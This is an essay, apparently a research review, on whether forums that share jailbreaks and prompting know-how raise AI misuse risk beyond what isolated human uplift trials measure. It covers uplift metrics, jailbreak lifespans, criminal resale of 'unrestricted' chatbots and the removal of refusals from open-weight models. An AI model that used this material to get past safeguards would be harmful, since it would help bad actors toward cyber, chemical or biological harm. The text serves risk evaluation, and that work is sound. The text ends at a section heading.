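# Misuse uplift from communities that share prompting know-how

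## What uplift is and what user communities share

People who use AI models trade advice about them. Most of it is harmless, such as how to word a request so that the model writes cleaner code, or which instructions keep it on task during a long job. Some of it is about getting a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent, and the people who want that range from curious users to criminals. They meet on web forums and chat servers, where anyone can copy what one member finds. The questions are how much this exchange adds to the misuse of AI models, whether tests that study one user at a time miss that addition, and how a test could measure what a group can get from a model.

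### Uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task, or at a harmless stand-in for it, with an AI model than without one. To measure it, an experimenter gives a model to one of two comparable groups and takes the difference between their success rates. If 10% succeed with the model and 4% succeed without it, the uplift is 6 percentage points. Experimenters use stand-ins because it would be unethical to ask volunteers to culture a pathogen or break into a hospital's network. The volunteers instead work on a safe laboratory procedure or a practice network, and the experimenter has to argue that success there predicts success at the harmful task.

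In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) count as uplift only the gain over conventional tools such as search engines, public documents and ordinary software. That seems right, because comparing the model with nothing would credit it with whatever a web search would have turned up. Gupta and colleagues (2026), who work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, also take public tools as the baseline. They complain that existing evaluations differ so much in their baselines, scoring and idea of a non-expert that readers can hardly compare the results.

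Usage of the word also varies, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects some of the variants. The research organisation RAND applies "uplift" to any gain in human performance from AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute ties it to bad actors and real-world harm. OpenAI has used it for the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next, with no human involved. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the term a misnomer in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, because some uplift trials found that people did no better with AI.

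Uplift can be measured as a ratio or as a difference, and the choice can change which task looks more worrying. Suppose 1,000 people attempt each of two tasks. On the hard task, 1 percent succeed with ordinary tools and 4 percent with a model. On the easier task, 50 percent succeed with ordinary tools and 75 percent with a model. By ratio, the hard task looks much more worrying, because the model quadruples the success rate there and raises it by only half on the easier task. By difference, the easier task looks more worrying, because the model produces 250 extra successes there and only 30 on the hard task.

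Vaccaro and colleagues favor the ratio as the main measure. It has no units, so researchers can use it to compare tasks scored in different ways. The ratio goes to infinity when people could not do the task unaided, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) likewise divides the probability that an attack succeeds with AI by the probability that it succeeds without.

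The ratio of success rates is unstable when few people succeed without the model. Suppose a trial has 100 people in each group, with one success without the model and four with it. If one more person in the unaided group gets lucky, the ratio drops from 4 to 2, while the difference drops from 3 percentage points to 2. The problem is worse when nobody in the unaided group succeeds. A group of twenty people with a true success rate of one in ten will produce no successes about one time in eight, and then a single success in the other group makes the ratio infinite. Larger samples would help, and Vaccaro and colleagues ask for them. Still, the difference is the safer default, and multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. The choice of measure already affects how people read real results. When Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had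 AI models with novices who had only the internet on biology tasks, the commentary *Novice Uplift?* compared the headline multiple of 4.16 with the underlying rise from 5 percent to 17 percent.

Neither figure measures severity. Thirty extra successes at something that could start an epidemic outweigh 250 at something that empties a few bank accounts. This is why *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift should be defined from an explicit account of who might do what. For a lone, unskilled actor with poor equipment, the measure might simply be whether the person finishes the procedure in a given time.

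### How people test for it

Developers and researchers mostly rely on three methods, including question benchmarks and red-teaming. Question benchmarks score a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. They are inexpensive and repeatable, and they don't involve users. In red-teaming, experts test safeguards by trying to make the model produce what it should withhold. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that these exercises end as soon as harmful text appears, so they don't show whether anyone could use it.

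Of these methods, only human trials measure uplift directly. The experimenter randomly assigns people to work with or without a model, then compares their results. In a single-user trial, each participant works alone and cannot exchange techniques with the others, whereas user communities exist to share them. Experimenters keep participants apart because if one passes a discovery to another, it is no longer clear whose access to what caused which result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this effect of one participant on another, known as spillover, among the threats to a trial's validity.

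### Getting past refusals and getting better answers

Safeguards are measures a developer takes to stop a model from helping with harm, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts and banning some. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should refuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) isolates the effect of a jailbreak by testing a model on a hazardous request, then testing it again after transforming the request with an evasive technique, to see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, which makes it well suited to sharing because users who want different things can use the same text.

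Prompting know-how is knowledge of how to get a wanted output from a model. It includes jailbreaks, but also ways to get a good answer to a question the model will answer anyway. Professionals call the latter elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of on a task. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI is general-purpose AI) defines elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities, so that an evaluator can measure the full range that people could probably reach.

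The methods are ordinary and don't involve tricking anybody. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompting a model to break a task into parts, giving it access to tools such as a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, and using software to take the model through rounds of revision. The gains can still be large. The institute cites research that found them comparable to the gains from using five to twenty times as much computing power in training.

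Two people can get very different results from the same model. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a given user gets and the best that anyone can get. If a newcomer who types the bare question gets a correct answer one time in ten, and the most skilled user gets one four times in ten, the newcomer's gap is 30 percentage points. In practice nobody observes the best possible result, so testers appoint a team to stand in for the most skilled users. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* accepts that no such team is more competent than the whole open-source community, but argues that a good team can still match a lone terrorist.

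The gap can also change as users gain experience. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people conflate how well users do with AI today and how well they would do with the same model after a few years of getting better at using it. A trial with newcomers measures today's performance, but a decision to release a model depends a good deal on how well people will later use it.

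Someone can be skilled at getting past refusals and still get nothing useful from the model. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) examined cybercrime forums and found excited posts from people whose jailbroken chatbots would talk about illicit subjects. The conversations they pasted were mostly in very general terms, so the jailbreaks had achieved little beyond stopping the refusals.

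The distinction between getting past a model's safeguards and prompting it well matters because developers may run some of their trials with the safeguards switched off. This is a sensible precaution, since the result then does not depend on safeguards that someone may later defeat. It gives every participant the access a perfect jailbreak would provide, and no forum could improve on that access. But it does not teach participants how to prompt the model. If 10 percent of participants, each working alone, succeed with the unguarded model, that figure is not necessarily a ceiling. People who had spent months comparing notes on how to set the model up for that sort of task might reach 25 percent with the same version. Unless the experimenters taught participants to prompt well, the trial does not measure how much that knowledge would help.

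Such a trial can therefore overstate what people can do if they would never have found a working jailbreak, and understate it if someone would have shown them a better way to work. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. Leaving the safeguards on doesn't solve the problem, because the success rate alone doesn't show whether participants failed because the model refused or because they asked badly.

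### Who shares, and what they pass on

Hobbyists are the most visible group. They share prompts for enjoyment or to get better results at work, and jailbreaks are a small part of what they share. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts from forums, chat servers, prompt-collection sites and public datasets, and about 9 percent of them were jailbreaks.

Public testing games draw some of the same people. An organiser makes a model available, lists things it must not do, and rewards anyone who gets it to do them. Vaccaro and colleagues count such community-scale events as a supplement to red-teaming. In these events, participants can report the faults they find to someone who wants to fix them.

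Hughes and colleagues studied criminal forum threads that mention AI, from November 2022 to July 2026. They saw members requesting and sharing jailbreaks for mainstream models, along with recipes for using generated text and images in fraud and other money-making schemes. They saw very little discussion of how to prompt well beyond jailbreaking, and nothing like the joint work on prompts that sustains communities around AI images, music or legitimate programming. If this is right, the knowledge of how to get better answers is mainly shared in public by people with no bad intentions, and anyone who wants to misuse it can read it. However, anyone could join the forums studied, and closed groups may behave differently.

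Paid resellers often trade on the same forums. They sell accounts on the main chatbot services, help with evading bans, and chatbots that they advertise as unrestricted. A buyer of one of these chatbots needs no know-how, because the seller has supposedly applied it already, though often little was required. People who claimed to have built one widely publicised criminal chatbot said that it was only an unrestricted language model and that anyone could get equally good results with a well-known jailbreak. Some sellers offer access that does not exist, and Hughes and colleagues saw a marked rise in such offers in 2026.

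These groups overlap. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, a firm that tracks online threats, said that jailbreaking had grown from a niche interest into an ecosystem with a division of labour. People come across techniques in one place, develop them together in another, and sell or promote the results elsewhere. Breaking a developer's rules can be legal, which IT Brew gives as one reason that people who mean harm are hard to track.

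The things users share differ in how much skill the recipient needs. A prompt text needs almost none, since a user can paste in a jailbreak without knowing why it works. Tools and instruction files for agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions with software instead of just replying, need similarly little. An instruction file, often called a "skill", sets out one person's way of doing a job so that another person's agent can follow it. Hughes and colleagues report heavy demand for these files on crime forums since January 2026. Advice takes more skill to use. Forum members repeatedly told one another that a coding assistant is of little use to someone who cannot spot its mistakes, and pasting in someone else's text does not give a user that ability.

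Members also tell each other which techniques have stopped working. Someone working alone who gets a refusal cannot easily tell whether the technique no longer works or they used it badly, and may waste days finding out. On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, members complained from late 2024 onwards that new jailbreaks for mainstream models lasted a week or only a few days. Some turned to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These were slower and generally worse, but their developers could not update copies people had already downloaded, so old jailbreaks kept working.

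## The case that single-user tests understate the risk

Single-user trials measure what people can do alone, but people who misuse models can read what others have posted. This difference is the basis of an argument that such trials are too reassuring. The argument runs as follows:

- Many people look for ways to get more out of a model than its developer intends, far more than any trial could recruit.
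- Once one of them finds a technique, others can copy it at almost no cost.
- People who could never have found the technique can still use it.
- A trial that keeps its participants apart has few searchers and no copying, so it misses nearly all of this.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) come close to saying this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and theirs concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They warn that its safeguards may weaken after release, because a much larger pool of people can then look for ways around them. Even people who mean no harm may find and share a jailbreak, perhaps a universal one, which novices who do mean harm can then use. Their definition of a universal jailbreak requires the procedure to be automatic or trivial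 for a person to carry out.

The claim that trials miss all this rests on how experimenters run them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* kept participants apart so that they could not copy one another, because it was designed to model a lone actor. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that participants who know each other may help each other, and classes this as "cheating". Keeping participants apart prevents such help, but it also removes the sharing of know-how that the argument is about. The laboratory study acknowledges that uplift in groups matters too.

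### The arithmetic of a pooled search

Suppose that one user in 2,000 finds a working technique, and that users search independently. These numbers are invented, as are the others in the worked examples below. If each user succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N users succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

because (1 − p)^N is the chance that every one of them fails. A trial in which 50 people use the model has about a 2.5% chance of including a finder. A community of 10,000 has about a 99.3% chance, and on average it will have five.

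Fifty model users is a realistic number for a trial. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with the people running them. The median study had 110 participants, and a trial with two equal groups gives the model to only half of them. An experimenter would need nearly 1,400 people using the model to have an even chance of including at least one finder. The laboratory team suggests at least 100 people to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time, but with 100 people the chance of seeing at least one such event is only 63%.

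Suppose the technique reaches 10% of the community, or 1,000 people, and still works for half of them. Then 500 people (5% of the community) have a working technique. If the same 10,000 people had worked in isolation, only the five finders (0.05%) would have one. Copying has multiplied the number of holders by 100, and the trial has most likely recorded no holders.

This does not mean a hundred times as much harm. Suppose 4% of people can complete a harmful task without the technique and 20% can with it. If all 10,000 try, about 401 succeed in isolation and 480 succeed in the community, so the success rate rises from 4.0% to 4.8%. The gap is larger if people who want to do harm are more eager than average to find the technique. If it reaches 60% of them and half of those get it to work, 8.8% succeed. The trial's error therefore depends much more on how widely techniques spread among people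 with harmful aims than on whether somebody finds one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give a more general version of the search formula. They consider queries instead of users and give each query its own probability p_i of producing the harmful behaviour, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − ∏(1 − p_i). They worry about scale because test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

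Jones and colleagues also show that a small test can be used to estimate the risk of rare failures. A query that fails once might succeed one time in several hundred, and a tester can estimate that probability. The highest probabilities in a batch rise predictably as the batch grows, so they could extrapolate to larger batches. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. However, the method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries and that the people sending them don't adapt. Forum members read about what failed and try something else, so the forecast accounts for the number of attempts but not for what members learn between them.

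### When the assumptions fail

People on the same forum may all try the same things. In an extreme case, the 10,000 users form 100 groups and everyone in a group makes identical attempts. There are then only 100 separate searches, and the chance that anyone finds the technique falls from 99.3% to 4.9%.

Contact between searchers can also make them more effective, since one person's near miss may save the next person a week of work. This process, called collective elicitation, matters most for techniques that are hard to find. If one user in 100,000 would find a technique alone, a community of 10,000 people searching independently has a 9.5% chance of finding it. If sharing partial discoveries makes each member ten times as likely to succeed, the chance rises to 63%. The formula's estimate can therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether members mostly repeat one another's attempts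 or improve on them.

Users also differ in skill. Suppose 9,900 members have no chance of finding the technique, and each of the other 100, all enthusiasts, has a one in 20 chance. The average chance is still one in 2,000, and the community will still almost certainly find the technique. But participants in a trial that recruits only people like the 9,900 will never find it, however large the trial is. Many misuse trials recruit novices on purpose, which strengthens the argument.

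The calculation also assumes that finders publish. Some will keep the technique to themselves, sell it, or report it to the developer for a reward. If one finder in five publishes, the chance that anyone in the community publishes a technique drops to 63%, and if one in twenty does, it drops to 22%. A sale still passes the technique on, though probably to fewer people. A report may let the developer fix the weakness before anyone else learns of it.

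Readers also have to pick the working technique out of a lot of bad advice. If nine useless suggestions accompany each good one, and each reader tries one at random, the number of holders falls from 500 to 50, or 0.5% of the community, which is still ten times the figure for isolated users. Readers will do better than this if they can see what has worked. *What Victims Take Away* (2026), a study of a game in which players use prompts to attack one another's defences, found that players reused attacks that had beaten them far more than attacks that had narrowly failed. Those players knew that the attack had worked, but someone reading a forum may have only the poster's word for it.

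Users can easily test a tip for stopping a model from refusing, because they see at once whether it still refuses. Tips for getting better answers are much harder to test. A novice who follows advice on how to get laboratory instructions out of a model may need weeks to discover that the instructions are wrong, and may then blame their own lab technique. So the claim that unskilled people can use what others find is more convincing for jailbreaks than for other prompting know-how.

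How long a technique lasts follows the opposite pattern. Developers try to fix jailbreaks, but they have no reason to fix a way of asking that gets better answers, because their paying customers want it too. If a developer's fix means a technique works for one reader in 100 instead of one in two, only ten people in a community of 1,000 benefit, compared with five if they all worked alone.

### What a borrowed jailbreak saves

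Clymer and colleagues offer a way to turn a shared jailbreak into a change in risk. They treat safeguards as a cost in time. A novice who makes r requests at a rate of Q a day needs r/Q days with an unguarded model. With safeguards, the same progress takes

r/Q + E(r)

days, where E(r) is the time spent getting around the safeguards. The extra time reduces risk because many people will give up before they succeed.

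A novice who needs 200 requests and makes ten a day would finish in 20 days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the total is 80, and a novice willing to spend only a month on the project would never finish. But if the novice can find a universal jailbreak on a forum in one day, the project takes 21 days, which is within the month. A tester who measured the 60 days by watching people work alone would overestimate the delay for everyone who reads the forum.

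The model also treats each attempt as independent. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, though they think a developer can make all of them cautious. Provided each person's chance of success is estimated correctly, dependence between attempts doesn't change the expected amount of harm, but it does change the timing, because a shared jailbreak can make many attempts succeed within the same few weeks.

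They explored this with a simulation in which novices begin their attempts at different times and a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards. Risk climbed quickly and then levelled off at a higher rate. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the hypothetical developer's limit, and the developer had promised to respond within one month. But the simulation assumes that releasing the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt. A widely publicised jailbreak could well attract people who had not thought of trying, which would leave the developer less time.

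They recommend continuing to test after release, with red-teamers who may search the internet for other people's jailbreaks and buy them on black markets. This would waste money if testers working from their own ideas could already come up with jailbreaks as good as those a forum reader has.

### Skills and tools that come later

When participants use a model without safeguards, the argument depends on whether people could learn to get better answers than the participants did.

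Luca Righetti of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, discussed this possibility in February 2026. He had helped run a laboratory trial in which models had no significant effect on how many novices completed the core tasks. He wrote that such a trial measures the combination of the model's maximum capability and the participants' ability to use it. Many participants may be slow to learn how to use it well. In his trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although images might have helped them work out why an experiment was failing. Righetti says more data is needed to know whether uploading images would have helped. If it would have, one user could pass the tip on to another in a sentence.

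He also points out that outside developers could need months to build tools and techniques that make a model more useful. A trial that ends before then cannot include them. But four new frontier models came out during his trial, so users may switch models before anyone has learned to get the most out of the old one. This matters less if the know-how carries over to the next model.

Righetti says that nobody yet knows whether trials over- or underestimate real-world effects, and that his trial led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. He argues that if trials do underestimate what people can do, policymakers should not rely on them alone. He is not writing about forums, and his trial provides no evidence for extending the argument from participants who learn slowly to communities that learn together.

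He would like large trials perhaps twice a year, with developers tightening safeguards if a trial shows they need to. As he says, this works only if a release decision can be at least partly reversed. It would not help with an open-weight model, because people will still have their copies when they later learn to use it better.

Other evidence suggests that novices leave some of a model's ability unused. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning. Scale AI reported that in the trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, the best model working alone often did better than non-experts using models.

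Professional testers can also underestimate what a model can do. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) argue that relying only on evaluations by a single team "may be insufficient". They work at Palisade Research, which favours opening evaluations to competing teams. On one set of hacking exercises, published research had reported success rates of up to 40% for an OpenAI model, and a later team raised this to 92% after five weeks' work. Petrov and Volkov suggest that later teams may do better because of accumulated knowledge, greater effort or luck. A community whose members share what they learn has an advantage in all three. But the later team were researchers, so their success doesn't show that a forum would have done as well.

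People who improve a model in this way do not need a developer's budget. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, found that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They expected that such improvements would be hard to govern because a wide range of people could make them.

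How skilled a test team must be depends on which attackers it represents. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that misuse evaluations work only if the evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. They think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs who lack resources and expertise, and Redwood Research similarly thinks a good team can match a lone terrorist. Both comparisons assume that amateurs have only the techniques they can work out themselves. If amateurs can copy techniques from a forum, the team has to match the most skilled person willing to post there.

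## The case that existing tests already cover the risk

There are four independent arguments that existing tests already cover what communities add. The first is that developers' own testers already match the most skilled person on any forum. The others are that shared techniques soon stop working, that the hardest parts of serious harm are things no prompt can supply, and that communities also help people who have no AI.

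### Tests without safeguards

If testers remove a model's refusals before testing it, their results already cover what people could get from it by sharing ways around those refusals. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* takes this approach. Testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that guides a model through a task). OpenAI says this approximates the "high end of expected elicitation" by people trying to misuse the model.

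Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, went further before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss. To simulate an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, they trained the model to stop refusing and trained it further on biology problems. For comparison, they used a version of o3, a stronger OpenAI model, that did not refuse. They treated this version as an "upper-bound proxy" for what someone could get by jailbreaking or by splitting a harmful request into harmless pieces.

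The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology benchmarks. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the retrained model did not reach the "High" level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Wallace and colleagues also asked the model each question several times and took the most common answer, but this did not improve its scores on the two biology tests where they tried it.

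If a team with those resources could not get the model past the risk threshold, a few thousand people swapping prompts probably couldn't either. This is a good argument about how the model answers test questions, but a weaker one about what people could do with its answers, because nobody in these tests had to use them.

Human trials come closer, but they are rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one by Anthropic and none by six other developers. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, some of them with a version of Claude without safeguards. In the laboratory trial that Righetti helped to run, participants received four hours of training in using the models, which had no safety classifiers (filters that flag risky requests). Even so, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring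 Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, warn against reading the result as a worst-case estimate, partly because novices may get better at prompting.

However, neither how much participants used the models nor how many images they uploaded predicted success at growing cells, one of the trial's tasks. This is weak evidence against the idea that a tip about images would have changed the outcome. But people who are stuck may well ask more questions, so heavy use is a poor measure of skilled use.

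OpenAI itself gives the best reply to the upper-limit argument. Directly after describing its tests, it says it regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better scaffolds and techniques. It repeated this in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, May 2026). Zach Stein-Perlman objected in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". He is right that a lower bound can't reassure anyone by itself. OpenAI says it adds safety margins, but to choose a margin it has to estimate how much users will improve on its testers, which is what the two sides dispute.

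Expert testing can also be limited. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic's conclusion that its model could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. But it notes that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test, the model could use a million tokens, worth about $50, while human participants had two to three hours. The review estimates that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. A community with more time and money might get more out of the model than that test did.

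### How long a shared technique lasts

Tests that leave the safeguards on need a different defence, since a jailbreak could change their results. The argument is that most shared jailbreaks never worked or, as members of crime forums complained, soon stop working. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough friction to limit misuse at scale, and their main advice to policymakers is "don't panic". The wide sharing that makes a pooled search for jailbreaks look dangerous may also get each technique fixed sooner, because developers can read public forums too.

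However, a short life matters less if a replacement soon appears. Suppose that working jailbreaks turn up at random, on average one every T days, and each lasts L days. The share of the time when at least one works is

1 − e^(−L/T)

In a hypothetical example, if each jailbreak lasts five days and a new one appears every five days on average, someone who follows the forum has a working jailbreak 63% of the time. The share rises to 92% if a new one appears every two days, and falls to 22% if one appears every 20 days. Forum members' complaints that jailbreaks are short-lived are therefore not enough to show how often members have a working one, because that also depends on how often new ones appear.

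The novice in the earlier example, who needed 20 days of access to make 200 requests, would finish in about 32 days in the first case, 22 in the second and 90 in the third. Only the third is a long delay. But using the model over many days gives the developer more chances to notice misuse. OpenAI relies on monitoring to catch malicious users whom the model does not refuse. If each day of use carries a 5% chance of a ban, only 36% of people get through 20 days without one. Banned users can buy another account, though this costs money and the seller may be a scammer.

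This argument covers only jailbreaks, since developers have no wish to stop advice on getting better answers.

### What a prompt cannot supply

Doing something harmful is often harder than learning how to do it. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, discussed early trials by RAND and OpenAI that found little or no uplift from chatbots. He thought even those results might overstate the danger, because the trials tested whether people could find information, not whether they could make anything. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes laboratory skill as one of the main barriers for novices.

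In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with and without models rated YouTube their most helpful resource, above any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, more easily by watching than by reading. A better prompt would not change that. OpenAI similarly points out that nuclear weapons require fissile material and specialised equipment. In cybercrime, Hughes and colleagues argue that coding was never the main constraint, because criminals already use ready-made tools and struggle more with running the business.

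Motivation may be even scarcer. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history, which makes it hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people.

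Suppose a harmful project needs information, hands-on skill and money. One person in five can get the information, one in 20 has the skill and one in ten has the money, and these are independent. Of 10,000 people who try, ten succeed. If a forum doubles the share who can get the information, 20 succeed. How much the ten extra successes matter depends on the severity of the harm.

Assuming that laboratory skill and information are independent probably overstates how much the forum helps, though, because people with the skill usually know the subject too. If everyone with the skill already has the information, the forum produces no extra successes.

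The reply is that hands-on skill may partly consist of information. As Chow reported in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, a 2025 study found that models outperformed PhD virologists at solving laboratory problems. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that helped run the study, told Transformer that people may call this knowledge tacit because nobody can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience, whereas a model can. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* adds that AI could lower the barrier further as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised.

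The trial by Hong and colleagues offers some support for both sides. Growing cells, which people usually learn from a mentor, proved easier than the researchers had expected, even for participants without a model, so lacking hands-on skill or AI was less of a barrier there. Participants had much more trouble assembling DNA, partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. People who compared notes on how to get and check better answers might have reduced this problem of bad information.

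Models may also be able to help with organisation. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on long-term risks, told Transformer that the Aum Shinrikyo cult made a nerve agent for its 1995 attack in Tokyo but had not worked out how to release it. People already use models for that sort of planning.

### Novices or experts

If skill is the main barrier, trials with novices may test the wrong people. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virologist, than about novices. People with training know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they are likely to benefit from a new model first. A developer that waits for novices to succeed in a trial could discover the danger late.

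The case for studying novices is that there are many of them. If one person in a million wants to cause mass death, there would be 100 such people among 100 million untrained adults and 0.1 among 100,000 trained biologists. Even if the biologists were 100 times as likely to succeed, novices would account for ten times as many expected successes. But this assumes that a novice has some real chance of success, and that biologists are no more likely than anyone else to want to cause mass death. It also assumes that they act alone, whereas Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists.

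Developers have partly moved on from this dispute by setting separate thresholds. OpenAI has one for helping novices create known threats and another for helping experts develop new ones. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it said it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would help people with basic scientific backgrounds develop weapons. According to the review of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic now treats several models as able to give such people significant help with known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's tests therefore concentrate on whether a model can stand in for experts.

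The case that existing tests cover the risk from novices is weaker if a developer already assumes that its model could help them. The developer is then relying on its safeguards rather than on reassuring trial results. A shared jailbreak matters a great deal in that situation because it could remove the protection the developer's decision depends on.

The effect of sharing on experts is harder to guess. They need less advice about biology but may know little about prompting, and they can judge whether a tip produces sensible results. A trial of isolated novices does not measure what experts could gain from one another.

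### Help that needs no AI

Communities also teach people who don't use AI, so including communities in a test could make the measured uplift smaller. Suppose the earlier figures of 10% success with a model and 4% without one came from a single-user trial, and both groups were then allowed to consult a helpful community. If 15% now succeed with the model and 12% without it, uplift has fallen from 6 percentage points to 3. The single-user trial understated how well people do without the model because the experimenter had taken away their usual source of help.

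The forum research gives this argument some support. Hughes and colleagues found that low-skilled members got more use from ready-made scripts than from AI coding tools, and that newcomers valued learning from other people.

Whether a community shrinks uplift depends on what it shares. Prompting know-how is useless without a model, so it can raise the success rate only of people who have one. General advice about the task raises success rates with and without the model, but it might help model users more if it lets them spot the model's mistakes. For example, if success rises to 25% with the model and only 6% without it, uplift grows to 19 points. To find out whether uplift shrinks or grows, an experimenter would have to vary access to the model and access to a community separately.

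It would also be hard to keep AI out of the unaided group. Hughes and colleagues saw members filling forums with explanations written by chatbots, so a participant who reads a forum today gets some of a model's help indirectly. OpenAI avoids this in principle by comparing a model's help with that of tools available in 2021, but an experimenter can't easily give participants the 2021 internet. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said baselines are difficult in biology anyway, because of uncertain data and the role of tacit knowledge.

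Harm can rise even when uplift falls. In the example where uplift halves, the success rate among people with the model rises from 10% to 15%. Uplift is the right measure of how much the model adds, but people preparing for attacks should look at the total success rate.

### Models that anyone can download

Another argument is that nobody needs a jailbreak if they can download an unrestricted model. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already released versions of many open-weight models with refusals removed. When they did this to gpt-oss, refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. They also found that on most biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored as well as the released gpt-oss or nearly as well. If an unrestricted model is good enough for a given kind of harm, jailbreaking a guarded one adds little more than convenience.

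But the strongest models have safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two versions of the model it released in September, and the one for general use has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, Anthropic found in tests that its top model could give a would-be bioweapon maker capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". A jailbreak for that model would be valuable because downloadable models could not provide the same capabilities.

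The value of a jailbreak therefore depends on how far guarded models are ahead of open-weight ones. That lead can be small. In outside tests by SecureBio, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average. As open-weight models catch up, old jailbreaks matter less, but advice on getting better answers may matter more, because people can keep applying it to a model that nobody can withdraw.

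### Where the two views part

The disagreement turns on these questions of fact:

- Do people who exchange advice for months get more out of an unguarded model than trial participants and expert testers do?
- How often can someone who looks for a working jailbreak for a leading model find one, and for how much of a harmful project would it keep working?
- How much of the advice that people post is any good, and can readers tell?
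- Which steps defeat people who try to cause serious harm, and would better answers from a model get them past those steps?
- Who gains more from shared techniques, novices or people with training, and how many in each group want to do harm?
- Does a community raise success rates more among people who have a model than among people who don't?
- How far ahead of downloadable models are guarded ones at harmful tasks, and how long does each lead last?

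## What single-user trials measured and what they shut out

In 2026, researchers published three trials that compared people who had AI models with people who did not. Hong and colleagues tested novices in a laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues gave practice cyberattacks to novices and to people with more technical skill (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*).

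None of the trials compared people who could exchange advice about prompting with people who could not, so their results can't show directly how much difference isolation makes. But they recorded how participants used the models. Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on their own, which gives some idea of how much of the models' ability the participants left unused.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

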